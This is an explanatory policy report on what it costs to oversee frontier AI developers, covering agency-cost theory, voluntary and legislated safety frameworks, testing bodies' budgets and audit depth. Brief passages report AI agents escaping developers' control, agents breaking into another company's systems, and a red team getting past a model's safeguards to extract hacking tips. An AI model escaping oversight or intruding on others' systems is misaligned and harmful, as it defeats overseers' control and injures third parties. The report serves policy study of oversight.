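# What It Costs to Oversee Frontier AI Developers, and Whether Voluntary Safety Frameworks Help

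## What are the costs of oversight, and what is a voluntary safety framework?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Its leaders know far more about its models than outsiders do. They decide how thoroughly to test a model, when to release it and how well to guard it against theft, and if they decide badly, much of the harm may fall on people who had no say. Oversight is the attempt to watch and constrain those decisions. Governments pay for the regulators and testing institutes, and developers pay for security, staff and a lot of paperwork.

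Since 2023 a dozen developers have also published safety frameworks, documents in which they set out how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do at given risk levels. The first ones were voluntary in that no law required them. To judge whether they help, we need to know what oversight is supposed to achieve and what it costs. Economists have had a usable scheme for analyzing this for fifty years.

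### The three parts of an agency cost

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) based their advice to policymakers on several assumptions, including that frontier AI developers' incentives diverge from the public interest and that regulators lack expertise and information. Economists call a relationship with these two features a principal-agent problem. Here the public is the principal, with interests at stake, and must rely on the developer, the agent, which acts and knows more than the public does.

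The classic case is a company's manager and its shareholders. Suppose a manager owns a tenth of the company she runs and outside investors own the rest. She would like a grander office, which would cost the company $100,000 and is worth $30,000 to her. If she owned the whole company, she would not buy it. But she bears only $10,000 of the cost, so she buys it, and the other shareholders lose $90,000. She may also work a little less hard than a sole owner would, because nine-tenths of what her extra effort earns goes to the other shareholders.

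Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divided the cost of such an arrangement into three parts, and called the sum agency cost:

agency cost = monitoring cost + bonding cost + residual loss

Monitoring cost is what the principal spends to observe and constrain the agent. The shareholders might hire an accountant to check the expenses, or insist that the board approve any expense above $20,000. Jensen and Meckling included control as well as observation, so budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules all count as monitoring. Bonding cost is what the agent spends, or puts at stake, to guarantee her own conduct. The manager might pay for an audit herself, or sign a contract under which she repays any money she misspends. A bond can make the harmful act less likely, or ensure that the principal is compensated afterwards. Residual loss is whatever the agent's choices still cost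 the principal once monitoring and bonding are in place, such as a $19,000 sofa that falls below the approval limit.

Jensen and Meckling wanted to explain why agents pay to limit their own freedom to act. For example, companies voluntarily send accounts to their investors, and managers hire independent auditors to vouch for them. The legal scholars Goshen and Squire explain in *Principal Costs* that investors charge less for capital when they trust the manager. A voluntary safety framework looks similar to a voluntary audit, but the incentive of cheaper capital is largely missing in the AI case.

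### Why the cheapest arrangement leaves some loss

A principal can rarely watch everything an agent does. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt draws this point about overseeing AI systems from ordinary employment, where perfect information either costs too much or requires specialist skills that the principal lacks and hired the agent to provide.

Even if enough monitoring could reduce the loss almost to zero, buying that much would not be worthwhile. In an invented example, spending M on monitoring leaves an expected loss of 100·e^(−M/20), with both amounts in millions of dollars. With no monitoring, the expected loss is $100 million. Each additional million spent removes about 5% of the remaining loss, so early spending removes a lot and later spending removes very little.

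| Monitoring spending (M) | Expected loss that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 60.7 | 70.7 |
| 20 | 36.8 | 56.8 |
| 32 | 20.2 | 52.2 |
| 45 | 10.5 | 55.5 |
| 60 | 5.0 | 65.0 |
| 92 | 1.0 | 93.0 |

The total cost is lowest when one more unit spent on monitoring reduces the loss by exactly one unit. At spending M, the loss falls at a rate of 5·e^(−M/20) per unit spent. Setting that equal to 1 gives e^(M/20) = 5, so M = 20·ln 5, or about 32. The remaining loss is 100/5 = 20, so the total cost is about 52. A principal who wanted to reduce the loss to 1 would have to spend about 92, for a total cost of about 93, which is close to the loss of 100 with no monitoring.

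If the danger in this example were ten times as large, so that the loss without monitoring was 1,000, the best level of spending would rise from 32 to about 78, but the remaining loss would still be 20. If the danger stayed at its original size but monitoring were half as effective, with 40 in place of 20 in the exponent, the best level of spending would rise only from 32 to 37, while the remaining loss would double to 40. In this model, a bigger danger calls for more spending, but the amount of harm it makes sense to tolerate depends on how effective each unit of monitoring is, so better methods of checking reduce it.

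Real monitoring may not follow such a smooth curve. A test for a dangerous ability may be unavailable at any price this year and cheap the next. Jensen and Meckling also defined residual loss by assuming that both sides already spend the best amount on monitoring and bonding. Nobody overseeing an AI company knows that amount, so the observed loss will include both harm that was too expensive to prevent and harm that a modest extra effort would have prevented.

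### Where the comparison with developers breaks down

Jensen and Meckling described a contract in which a principal engages an agent and leaves some decisions to her. The public has no such contract with OpenAI or Anthropic. But Jensen and Meckling also wrote that agency costs arise wherever people cooperate, even when there is no clear principal or agent, and gave the writing of their own paper as an example. So one can still add up what outsiders spend, what the developer spends, and the harm that occurs despite both.

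The reason to expect a good outcome in the company does not carry over. There, investors foresee the grand office and pay less for their shares. The manager bears that cost herself, so she gains by finding the cheapest mix of monitoring and bonding. The public has no share price to mark down. A developer's customers and investors do bargain with it, and they may care about safety, but someone who falls ill in an epidemic that an AI model helped to start may never have been a customer. So the fact that developers and governments have settled on an arrangement is no evidence that it is efficient.

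The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes the related point that developers bear only part of the potential losses from the risks. In the worked example, if M is instead what the developer chooses to spend on its own safety measures, and it bears half of the loss, it will stop at about 18. That leaves a loss of 40, twice the loss at the level of spending that is best for everyone together. If the developer bears a fifth of the loss or less, it will spend nothing.

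A very large catastrophe reduces the developer's share of the loss further, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it may cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this problem, together with the hope of a government bailout, first among the distortions that lead firms to take too little care. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in the problem, but simple arithmetic shows the effect. A company with $50 billion in assets that runs a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $500 billion in damage imposes an expected loss of $500 million on the world. Its own expected loss from lawsuits is at most $50 million, a tenth as much. The $500 billion figure is in line with the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*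 (2023), which put a catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Goshen and Squire argue in *Principal Costs* that scholars who count only the agent's failings overlook the losses that principals cause, through mistakes when they lack expertise and through conflict and duplicated effort when there are many of them. AI oversight already has some of these problems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, summarised the relevant laws in July 2026. Developers have 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to California; New York and Illinois will require a report within 72 hours once their laws take effect in January 2027; and companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice have between two and fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm. Each of these authorities is an agent of the public with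 its own budget and politics. More oversight can therefore add cost without improving safety. The worked example assumes a single competent monitor, so it leaves out this possibility.

Residual loss is different from residual risk. Residual loss is the economists' term for everything the public still loses, after monitoring and bonding, because a developer chooses differently than the public would want. It could include lost privacy or a needlessly secretive research culture. Residual risk is a narrower engineering term for the expected harm from an AI system that remains after safeguards and oversight. It is roughly the part of residual loss that people have tried to quantify. But some of that harm would remain even if a developer did exactly what the public wished, because nobody yet knows how to prevent it. Strictly speaking, that portion is not the developer's fault, so it does not count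 as residual loss.

### One if-then commitment, step by step

Safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a model shows a stated dangerous capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained one example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The example addresses the danger that a model might take the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, and so greatly increase the number of people able to make one.

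The developer first sets a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In his example, a model crosses it when its advice would give a malicious user a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage.

Then someone has to find out whether a given model is near that line. Researchers can't run the ideal experiment, which would give ordinary people a model and basic equipment, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group who had no model. They can set harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise novices over a chat service. This shows which steps people get stuck on, and researchers can then turn the transcripts into quicker tests. Most often, they just ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

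The quick tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close. Testers can also miss an ability that better prompting or further training would have brought out, so careful developers try to get the best performance they can from a model, and some act before it reaches the threshold. This is roughly what happened in 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) record in *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone to build a biological weapon.

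Karnofsky's example requires two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of it, and may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Each safeguard is of little use without the other. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding phrasings that get around the refusal, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. To test the first safeguard, a developer can have a team try to get the dangerous advice out of the model, and count the safeguard as good enough only if the team fails.

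The last part is a decision rule for when the safeguards are not ready. The developer does not release the model, or even keep it, until they are. In practice, this means pausing further development when the warning signs appear.

The scheme is attractive on cost because the developer bears most of the expense only if the dangerous ability appears. People who expect that ability next year can therefore agree to the same promise as people who think it will never arrive. If the sceptics are right, the developer has paid for little more than some tests. Karnofsky acknowledges that whether a particular commitment is worth its cost still depends on where the threshold is set and how bad the weapon in question is.

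Company documents are less precise than his example. OpenAI's framework sets its "High" threshold for biology at giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A 2025 version of Anthropic's framework set its threshold at "significantly" helping people who have a basic technical background. Under a voluntary framework, someone who works for the developer decides what counts as meaningful or significant. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects such passages from twelve frameworks and counts how many of them contain each of nine elements.

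| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on the released model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Internal or outside accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for revising the framework | 12 |

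These counts measure only whether a framework includes an item, and a single vague sentence can be enough. Even so, a third of the companies gave no conditions under which they would stop developing a model, though all of them provided for changing their frameworks.

### From one company's policy to state law

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023 and says it was the first major AI company to issue one. The idea came from Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR. METR describes such frameworks carefully, but it helped invent them.

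In that first version, Anthropic borrowed its structure from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 would begin when access to a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or when a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. For level 3, the company promised security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights. It also promised not to release a level 3 model until expert testers had attacked it thoroughly and found no risk of catastrophe. It left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training any level 3 model. It said openly that it would pause if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to make them safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the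 2023 promise as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with frameworks of their own, and in May 2024 such frameworks became something like an industry norm. At a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta and China's Zhipu, had agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the voluntary text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies undertook to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to proceed only if they judged that "residual risks" would stay below those thresholds, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model at all.

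The same text gives the signatories wide discretion. They choose the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judge whether a model has crossed one. They may withhold commercially sensitive information if the harm from disclosing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. They may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve of them had published a framework, more than double the number at the start of that year. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had produced nothing, including Mistral AI, Zhipu and Inflection AI. Of the other two, IBM had offered a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Eight of the twenty had therefore missed the deadline by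 about ten months, and the Seoul text had no provision for missed deadlines.

Legislators then adopted the idea, as Karnofsky had hoped when he called voluntary commitments a way to prototype regulation. Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework or face a fine. A developer is large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law that will require a framework and a yearly independent audit starting a year later. The EU's AI Act applies to developers at a tenth of California's computing threshold, with some exceptions. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice must send their framework to the EU's AI Office. The public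 may see only a summary, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk. The office has had the power to enforce the rules since August 2026.

Having a framework is no longer voluntary for the largest companies, but they still choose much of what goes into it. The California law requires a developer to describe how it defines its thresholds, and METR points out that whatever the developer commits to in the document becomes legally binding.

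### What a framework would have to do

How good a safety framework is depends on what it is for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, says of its own results that loose wording may be appropriate if a company is using its framework to experiment with internal procedures, but much less so if outsiders are supposed to hold the company to it. The second purpose is the one that matters for oversight, and the three-part division of agency cost suggests what to look for.

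A framework could make monitoring cheaper, but only if it lets outsiders see which tests a developer ran, what the results were, and whether the promised safeguards are in place. A regulator or a journalist can compare the company's conduct with a stated threshold and a published test result, but a statement of good intentions gives them nothing to compare it with.

A voluntary safety framework could serve as a bond. Writing and publishing one costs a large company almost nothing, so it works as a bond only if the developer would lose something by breaking it, whether through a fine, a lost contract or a damaged reputation. Without such consequences, even a detailed framework gives the public no guarantee.

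A framework could also serve as a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise hard to break, or penalizes breaking it, even when the company no longer wants to keep it. This is a higher standard than serving as a bond. The penalty may be small compared with the value of releasing a model three months before a rival, and a company can avoid breaking its framework by revising it first. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports Jonas Schuett's argument that the high cost of a pause gives developers a strong incentive to comply only on the surface. A promise to pause is easy to keep in a quiet year, so only years in which a competitor was ahead and the safeguards were late provide evidence of whether the commitment holds.

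## How much do outsiders spend on monitoring frontier developers?

Outsiders spend about $100 million a year on monitoring frontier developers, judging by the public budgets of the main bodies that test frontier models. The British government provides most of that. The American government contributes about $15 million, and donors to METR, a non-profit evaluator, cover most of the rest. New pledges would raise the total to about $350 million if the recipients spent all the money in a single year, which they probably won't.

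Both totals are only rough measures of monitoring cost. They include the testing institutes' general research, which has little to do with any one company. They also leave out the EU's AI Office and the American state offices, whose work on frontier developers is hard to separate from their other duties.

### Evaluators that live on donations

METR's tax filing for 2024, which ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* reproduces, shows contributions of $13,603,035. METR spent $8,234,524 that year and kept the rest, so its spending is the better measure of what its monitoring cost. About half of the spending was pay. The filing shows no income from services, which means METR didn't charge anyone for its evaluations.

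On 14 August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than five times its contributions for all of 2024. Its plans for the money include evaluating developers' monitoring systems, investigating incidents and tracking how far AI is speeding up its own development. Donors often pay such commitments over several years, so $71 million is the most they could add to one year's spending.

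METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it does use a lot of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for the use of their models. The developers therefore cover part of the cost of their own evaluation, and METR would need more donations if they stopped. METR also receives some public money from the UK's AI Security Institute and through a small contract with the EU's AI Office, so adding up all these budgets counts a small amount twice.

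Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities and computing power, has grown to a similar size. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists three grants in 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, totaling $26.1 million. The largest, $22.7 million, came in October. Epoch helps outsiders understand the industry but doesn't inspect developers' safeguards, so it is included only in the higher total. Neither total includes smaller evaluators such as Apollo Research, Transluce and Redwood Research.

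### The public institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest of the public bodies. It tests leading models before release, advises ministers and funds outside research. Its research and development budget for 2026–27 is £60 million (about $80 million), £9 million less than the year before, according to DSIT (2026), the yearly explanation of spending plans that its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives to Parliament. The cut was part of a longer plan. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in 2025 that the institute would get £240 million under the government's multi-year settlement, an average of £60 million a year over four years.

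In October 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, the government changed course. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an additional £120 million for the institute. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists the same sum and £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to rogue agents. Neither report gives the number of years the money covers. If spread over three years, the £120 million would raise the institute's funding to about £100 million a year.

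The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. A letter from House members, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), puts the center's allocation at $10 million, out of $55 million for NIST's AI work and $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received the same amount in each of the two previous years.

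Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets disagree. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. The difference comes from a $10 million loan that the American center received from a federal fund for modernizing technology and is spending over two years. The center has about $15 million this year with the loan and $10 million without it.

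The administration has asked to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, while cutting funding for NIST's laboratory programs from $844 million to $729 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). A House bill would give the center $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes the center needs closer to $100 million, FedScoop reported in July, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would require.

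The British institute has roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Transformer reports that this is more than three times the American center's staff, so the center has perhaps 30.

| Body | Latest money figure | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $8.2 million spent in 2024; about $71 million committed in six months of 2026 | 25 technical staff listed, plus leadership, policy and operations |
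| Epoch AI | $26.1 million in grants from its main funder in 2026 | – |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million for 2026–27; £120 million more announced | About 100 |
| US center | $10 million for fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million of a loan | About 30 |

The EU's AI Office is harder to place in such a table because only some of its staff supervise the developers of the most capable models. When the European Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, more than the British institute has now, but their work also includes promoting AI research, supporting European companies and coordinating the rules for ordinary AI products. The office also buys technical help from bodies such as METR.

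The American states have spread the work across existing agencies. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and the attorney general enforces the law. New York put its new office inside its Department of Financial Services. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the claims. Receiving a document costs a state very little, but verifying it takes specialists, who so far work mostly for METR, the two national institutes and the developers.

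### Who gets the bill

Developers pay very little of this. DSIT, the British department, lists its income in some detail. Two of its regulators collect large sums from the industries they oversee: about £231 million for Ofcom, the communications regulator, and £121 million for the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. DSIT lists no such income for the AI Security Institute. The American center is funded by appropriations and its loan, and METR by donations.

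Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission charges the largest platforms a yearly supervisory fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains no equivalent fee for developers of general-purpose models, so the EU funds their supervision from its ordinary budget.

Illinois and New York may shift more of the cost to developers. In Illinois, the developer will pay for its yearly audit, and the state will have the cheaper job of checking that the audit took place. (Whether a company should choose and pay its own auditor is a separate problem.) New York's Department of Financial Services already recovers its costs from the banks and insurers it supervises, so it has a system it could use to charge AI developers. In California, a developer that complies with the law pays nothing toward the state's costs.

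The present arrangement is economically odd because the public bears the risk and also pays for the monitoring. In Jensen and Meckling's model, the manager pays for monitoring herself through a lower share price. A fee would shift the cost to the companies whose activities make the monitoring necessary. It would also free the budget from yearly appropriations, although an agency that depends on an industry's fees may grow reluctant to see that industry shrink.

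### As a share of one developer's revenue

For comparison with these budgets, Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic, a single large developer, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of that year, an annual rate of $68 billion.

The lower total takes only money that the main testing bodies are spending in a normal year:

- UK AI Security Institute, 2026–27: $80 million
- US center, including half of its loan: $15 million
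- METR, at its 2024 spending: $8 million

That comes to $103 million, or 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about 13 hours.

The higher total assumes that every new pledge turns into spending within one year. It replaces METR's $8 million with the full $71 million and adds Epoch AI's $26 million and the extra £120 million (about $160 million) for the British institute. The sum is $352 million, which Anthropic earns in just under two days. This is almost certainly too high for any actual year, but even with the doubtful items included, the total is only 0.5% of the same revenue.

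Even the lower percentage overstates how much monitors spend relative to the revenue of the companies they watch, because they also have to cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers. If all these companies together earned three times as much from AI as Anthropic does, the $103 million would be 0.05% of their AI revenue.

Revenue, the measure used here, also changes quickly. Anthropic's was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and the same $103 million would have been 1.8% of that quarter's annualized revenue. The share fell to a twelfth in one year, though nobody cut the monitoring. Congress gave the American center $10 million in each of three successive years, so its budget shrank relative to the industry.

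The right amount of spending depends on how much loss the next dollar would prevent, so a small share of company sales does not prove that too little is spent. Those sales could fund more monitoring if someone chose to collect the money. A levy of 0.15% on Anthropic's sales alone would pay for all the bodies in the lower total.

### Nuclear plants, banks and company accounts

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing as industries where on-site inspection is routine. Nuclear power has the most intensive arrangement, with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationing resident inspectors at every operating plant. Its rules require the plant's owner to give them rent-free offices and the same immediate access as regular employees, which is close to what evaluators now want from AI companies.

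In 2024 the commission had a budget of a little over $900 million, and it recovers most of this from the companies it licenses. American reactors produced about 780 terawatt-hours of electricity that year. At a wholesale price of $40 to $50 per megawatt-hour, that electricity was worth $31 billion to $39 billion, so the commission's budget was 2.4% to 3% of the industry's sales.

Bank supervision costs much less by this measure. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examines America's national banks and keeps teams of examiners permanently at the largest ones. It spends about $1.2 billion a year, nearly all of it collected from the banks. That is about 0.2% of those banks' net revenue, which is well over half a trillion dollars. The figure excludes spending by the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer, which supervise many of the same companies.

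A financial audit costs even less. A very large listed company typically pays its auditor between 0.01% and 0.1% of revenue, and small companies pay a higher share.

| Sector | Who checks | Cost as a share of revenue | The same share of Anthropic's annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Federal regulator, with resident inspectors | 2.4–3% | $1.6–2.0 billion |
| US national banks | Federal examiners, resident at the largest banks | About 0.2% | About $140 million |
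| Very large listed companies | Outside auditor, every year | 0.01–0.1% | $7–68 million |

The figures for the three older sectors are round numbers from about 2024 and support only order-of-magnitude comparisons. On this scale, current spending on AI monitoring appears reasonable compared with a financial audit but small compared with nuclear regulation. When spread over the whole industry, it is also lower than spending on bank supervision.

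The comparison is unreliable for three reasons. The nuclear regulator's budget also pays for licensing new designs and regulating medical and industrial uses of radioactive material. Inspection costs depend on how many sites and systems there are to inspect, whereas revenue depends on prices, so a rise in electricity prices would reduce nuclear oversight spending as a share of revenue even if the oversight stayed the same. Most importantly, bank examiners and accountants check companies against rules that took decades to settle, while AI evaluators are still working out what to measure and spend much of their budget on research into how to do the job. That research spending may shrink once the methods mature, or it may not, since the models keep changing.

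### What a deeper look requires

A monitoring budget is weak evidence of quality unless we know how deeply the monitors can investigate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for grading this. At low levels, an auditor mostly has to trust what the company supplies, and this reliance on trust decreases as the levels rise. The proposal is openly ambitious, and its lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

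**Level 1** was the best existing practice in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. In practice, outside testers have usually accessed a model through a remote interface shortly before its release, with perhaps a few weeks to try to bring out dangerous abilities or break the safeguards. This can catch honest mistakes, such as a capability that the developer's own tests missed. It can't rule out that the company uses a more capable model internally with weaker safeguards, or that it left an unfavorable result out of the documents it handed over.

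**Level 2** gives the auditor more non-public information and covers the whole company. Depending on the scope, an auditor might read governance records, interview staff, look at how the company trained its models and check how it allocated its computing power. By comparing these sources, the auditor can notice that a release took place before the safety tests had finished, or that a written security rule isn't followed. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and level 1 as a baseline for the rest. A company could still deceive a level 2 auditor with consistent false records and well-briefed staff.

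**Levels 3 and 4** were neither technically nor organizationally feasible in January 2026. Level 3 would leave fewer assumptions unchecked, and so less room for deception. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out deception on any scale that matters. That standard is very demanding because the auditor must show that something doesn't exist, such as a hidden training run or a second set of logs. A company's own records can't prove this, since the company could have altered them. The auditor would need independent evidence of what the company's computers did, and the methods for getting it are still at the research stage.

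Oversight takes time at every level. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between. At level 2 or above, outsiders would therefore have to keep people on the job all year, so the cost of a single inspection is a poor basis for estimating the total. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to work continuously and to publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

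The British institute's $80 million budget comes to $800,000 per staff member per year, including computing and research grants. At that rough rate, METR's first embedded assessment, which used three weeks of one person's time, would cost about $46,000. Keeping ten people permanently at each of five developers would cost $40 million a year, hundreds of times as much but still only 0.06% of Anthropic's annualized revenue. It would also take 50 qualified people, which is half the staff of the British institute and more than the whole American center employs.

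### The shortage of people and access

Finding those 50 people is much harder than doubling a budget. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the experts who can test these models would easily earn more at private companies. He hopes to attract them for limited tours of duty. METR's highest-paid listed employee earned $243,560 in 2024, which is a good salary at almost any employer but low for a frontier developer.

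The field is small enough that people move around within it. Of those who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, two have joined Coefficient Giving, one has gone to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. When someone moves to a developer, outside monitors lose a person who understands how to check these companies.

A skilled team with access can find weaknesses quickly. Members of the British institute's red team, who simulate attacks on AI systems, broke through the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours and got hacking tips from it, The Star reported in May. The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. The institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26.

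AI may relieve some of the shortage, since software can already read more logs than any human team. But Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators who went to OpenAI last summer, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators also couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. A larger grant might have reduced their reliance on AI agents by paying for more analysts, but it wouldn't have secured this access, which only OpenAI could give.

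The American center shows that money isn't enough, even for a government body. Transformer reports that the center has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, yet had only a peripheral role when the administration restricted access to two Anthropic models and delayed an OpenAI release. No company or federal agency has to act on its findings. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, and by November it had no permanent leader and staff were reporting informally to a White House office, ABC News found. Even with a budget of $100 million, the center could still be barred from telling the public anything about its tests. The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with those same models list several vulnerabilities it found.

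Access also determines which companies are scrutinized. Between March and early November 2026, METR listed eight reviews or evaluations of developers' models, reports and monitoring systems. Six concerned Anthropic and two concerned OpenAI. None concerned Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although METR's donors had by then pledged enough to pay for much more work. Some reviews also came late. METR published its comments on two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, and Anthropic had released another model in the meantime.

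## How much do oversight and safeguards cost the developers themselves?

For a large frontier developer, paperwork is almost certainly the cheapest part of oversight. The most expensive is probably holding back a finished model, at least when the delay lasts more than a month or so. Most published estimates are for paperwork. Anthropic has released a few figures on running its safeguards, but the cost of a delay has to be estimated from assumptions.

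A developer's bonding cost, the amount it spends to guarantee its conduct to others, should include only spending it would not otherwise have made. Even if nobody oversaw it, a developer would guard its model weights, because they are among its most valuable property, and would test a model before selling it. Counting its whole security budget would therefore overstate its bonding cost.

### Paperwork and reporting

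Official estimates for the new laws mostly cover government spending. In August 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimated that the state's Justice Department would spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff. It gave no estimate for developers. A September analysis, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), repeated these figures, although legislators had by then dropped a yearly audit from the bill and moved incident reports to another agency. It addressed developers' costs only by quoting the bill's sponsors, who called the new duties minimal compared with what developers already did voluntarily.

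New York's final law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, divides the running costs of its new AI office among the large developers but doesn't specify an amount. If the office cost $2 million a year and six developers split that equally, each would pay about $330,000. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions similar fees in Illinois, also without amounts. The European Commission assessed the costs of its AI Act in 2021, but legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later, so the assessment doesn't cover them.

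The closest thing to an official estimate of developers' compliance burden comes from a proposed federal rule that never took effect. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. It estimated that up to 15 companies would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on reporting, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. Trade groups replied that the estimate was much too low.

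Such estimates generally have a poor record. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) cites a federal review of 200 paperwork estimates, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

### Language models as compliance officers

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, instead asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as the compliance officer of a company subject to a new rule and estimate the hours the company would need to comply in the first year and in each later year. The first test used two California privacy rules and the federal reporting rule.

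| Rule | Official first-year hours per company | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California: automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal: quarterly AI reports | 333 | 280 | 380–1,140 |

Rinehart took the higher numbers as a sign that officials underestimate the burden. But ChatGPT's first-year estimates were mostly below the official ones for two of the three rules, so the result depends on which model is used.

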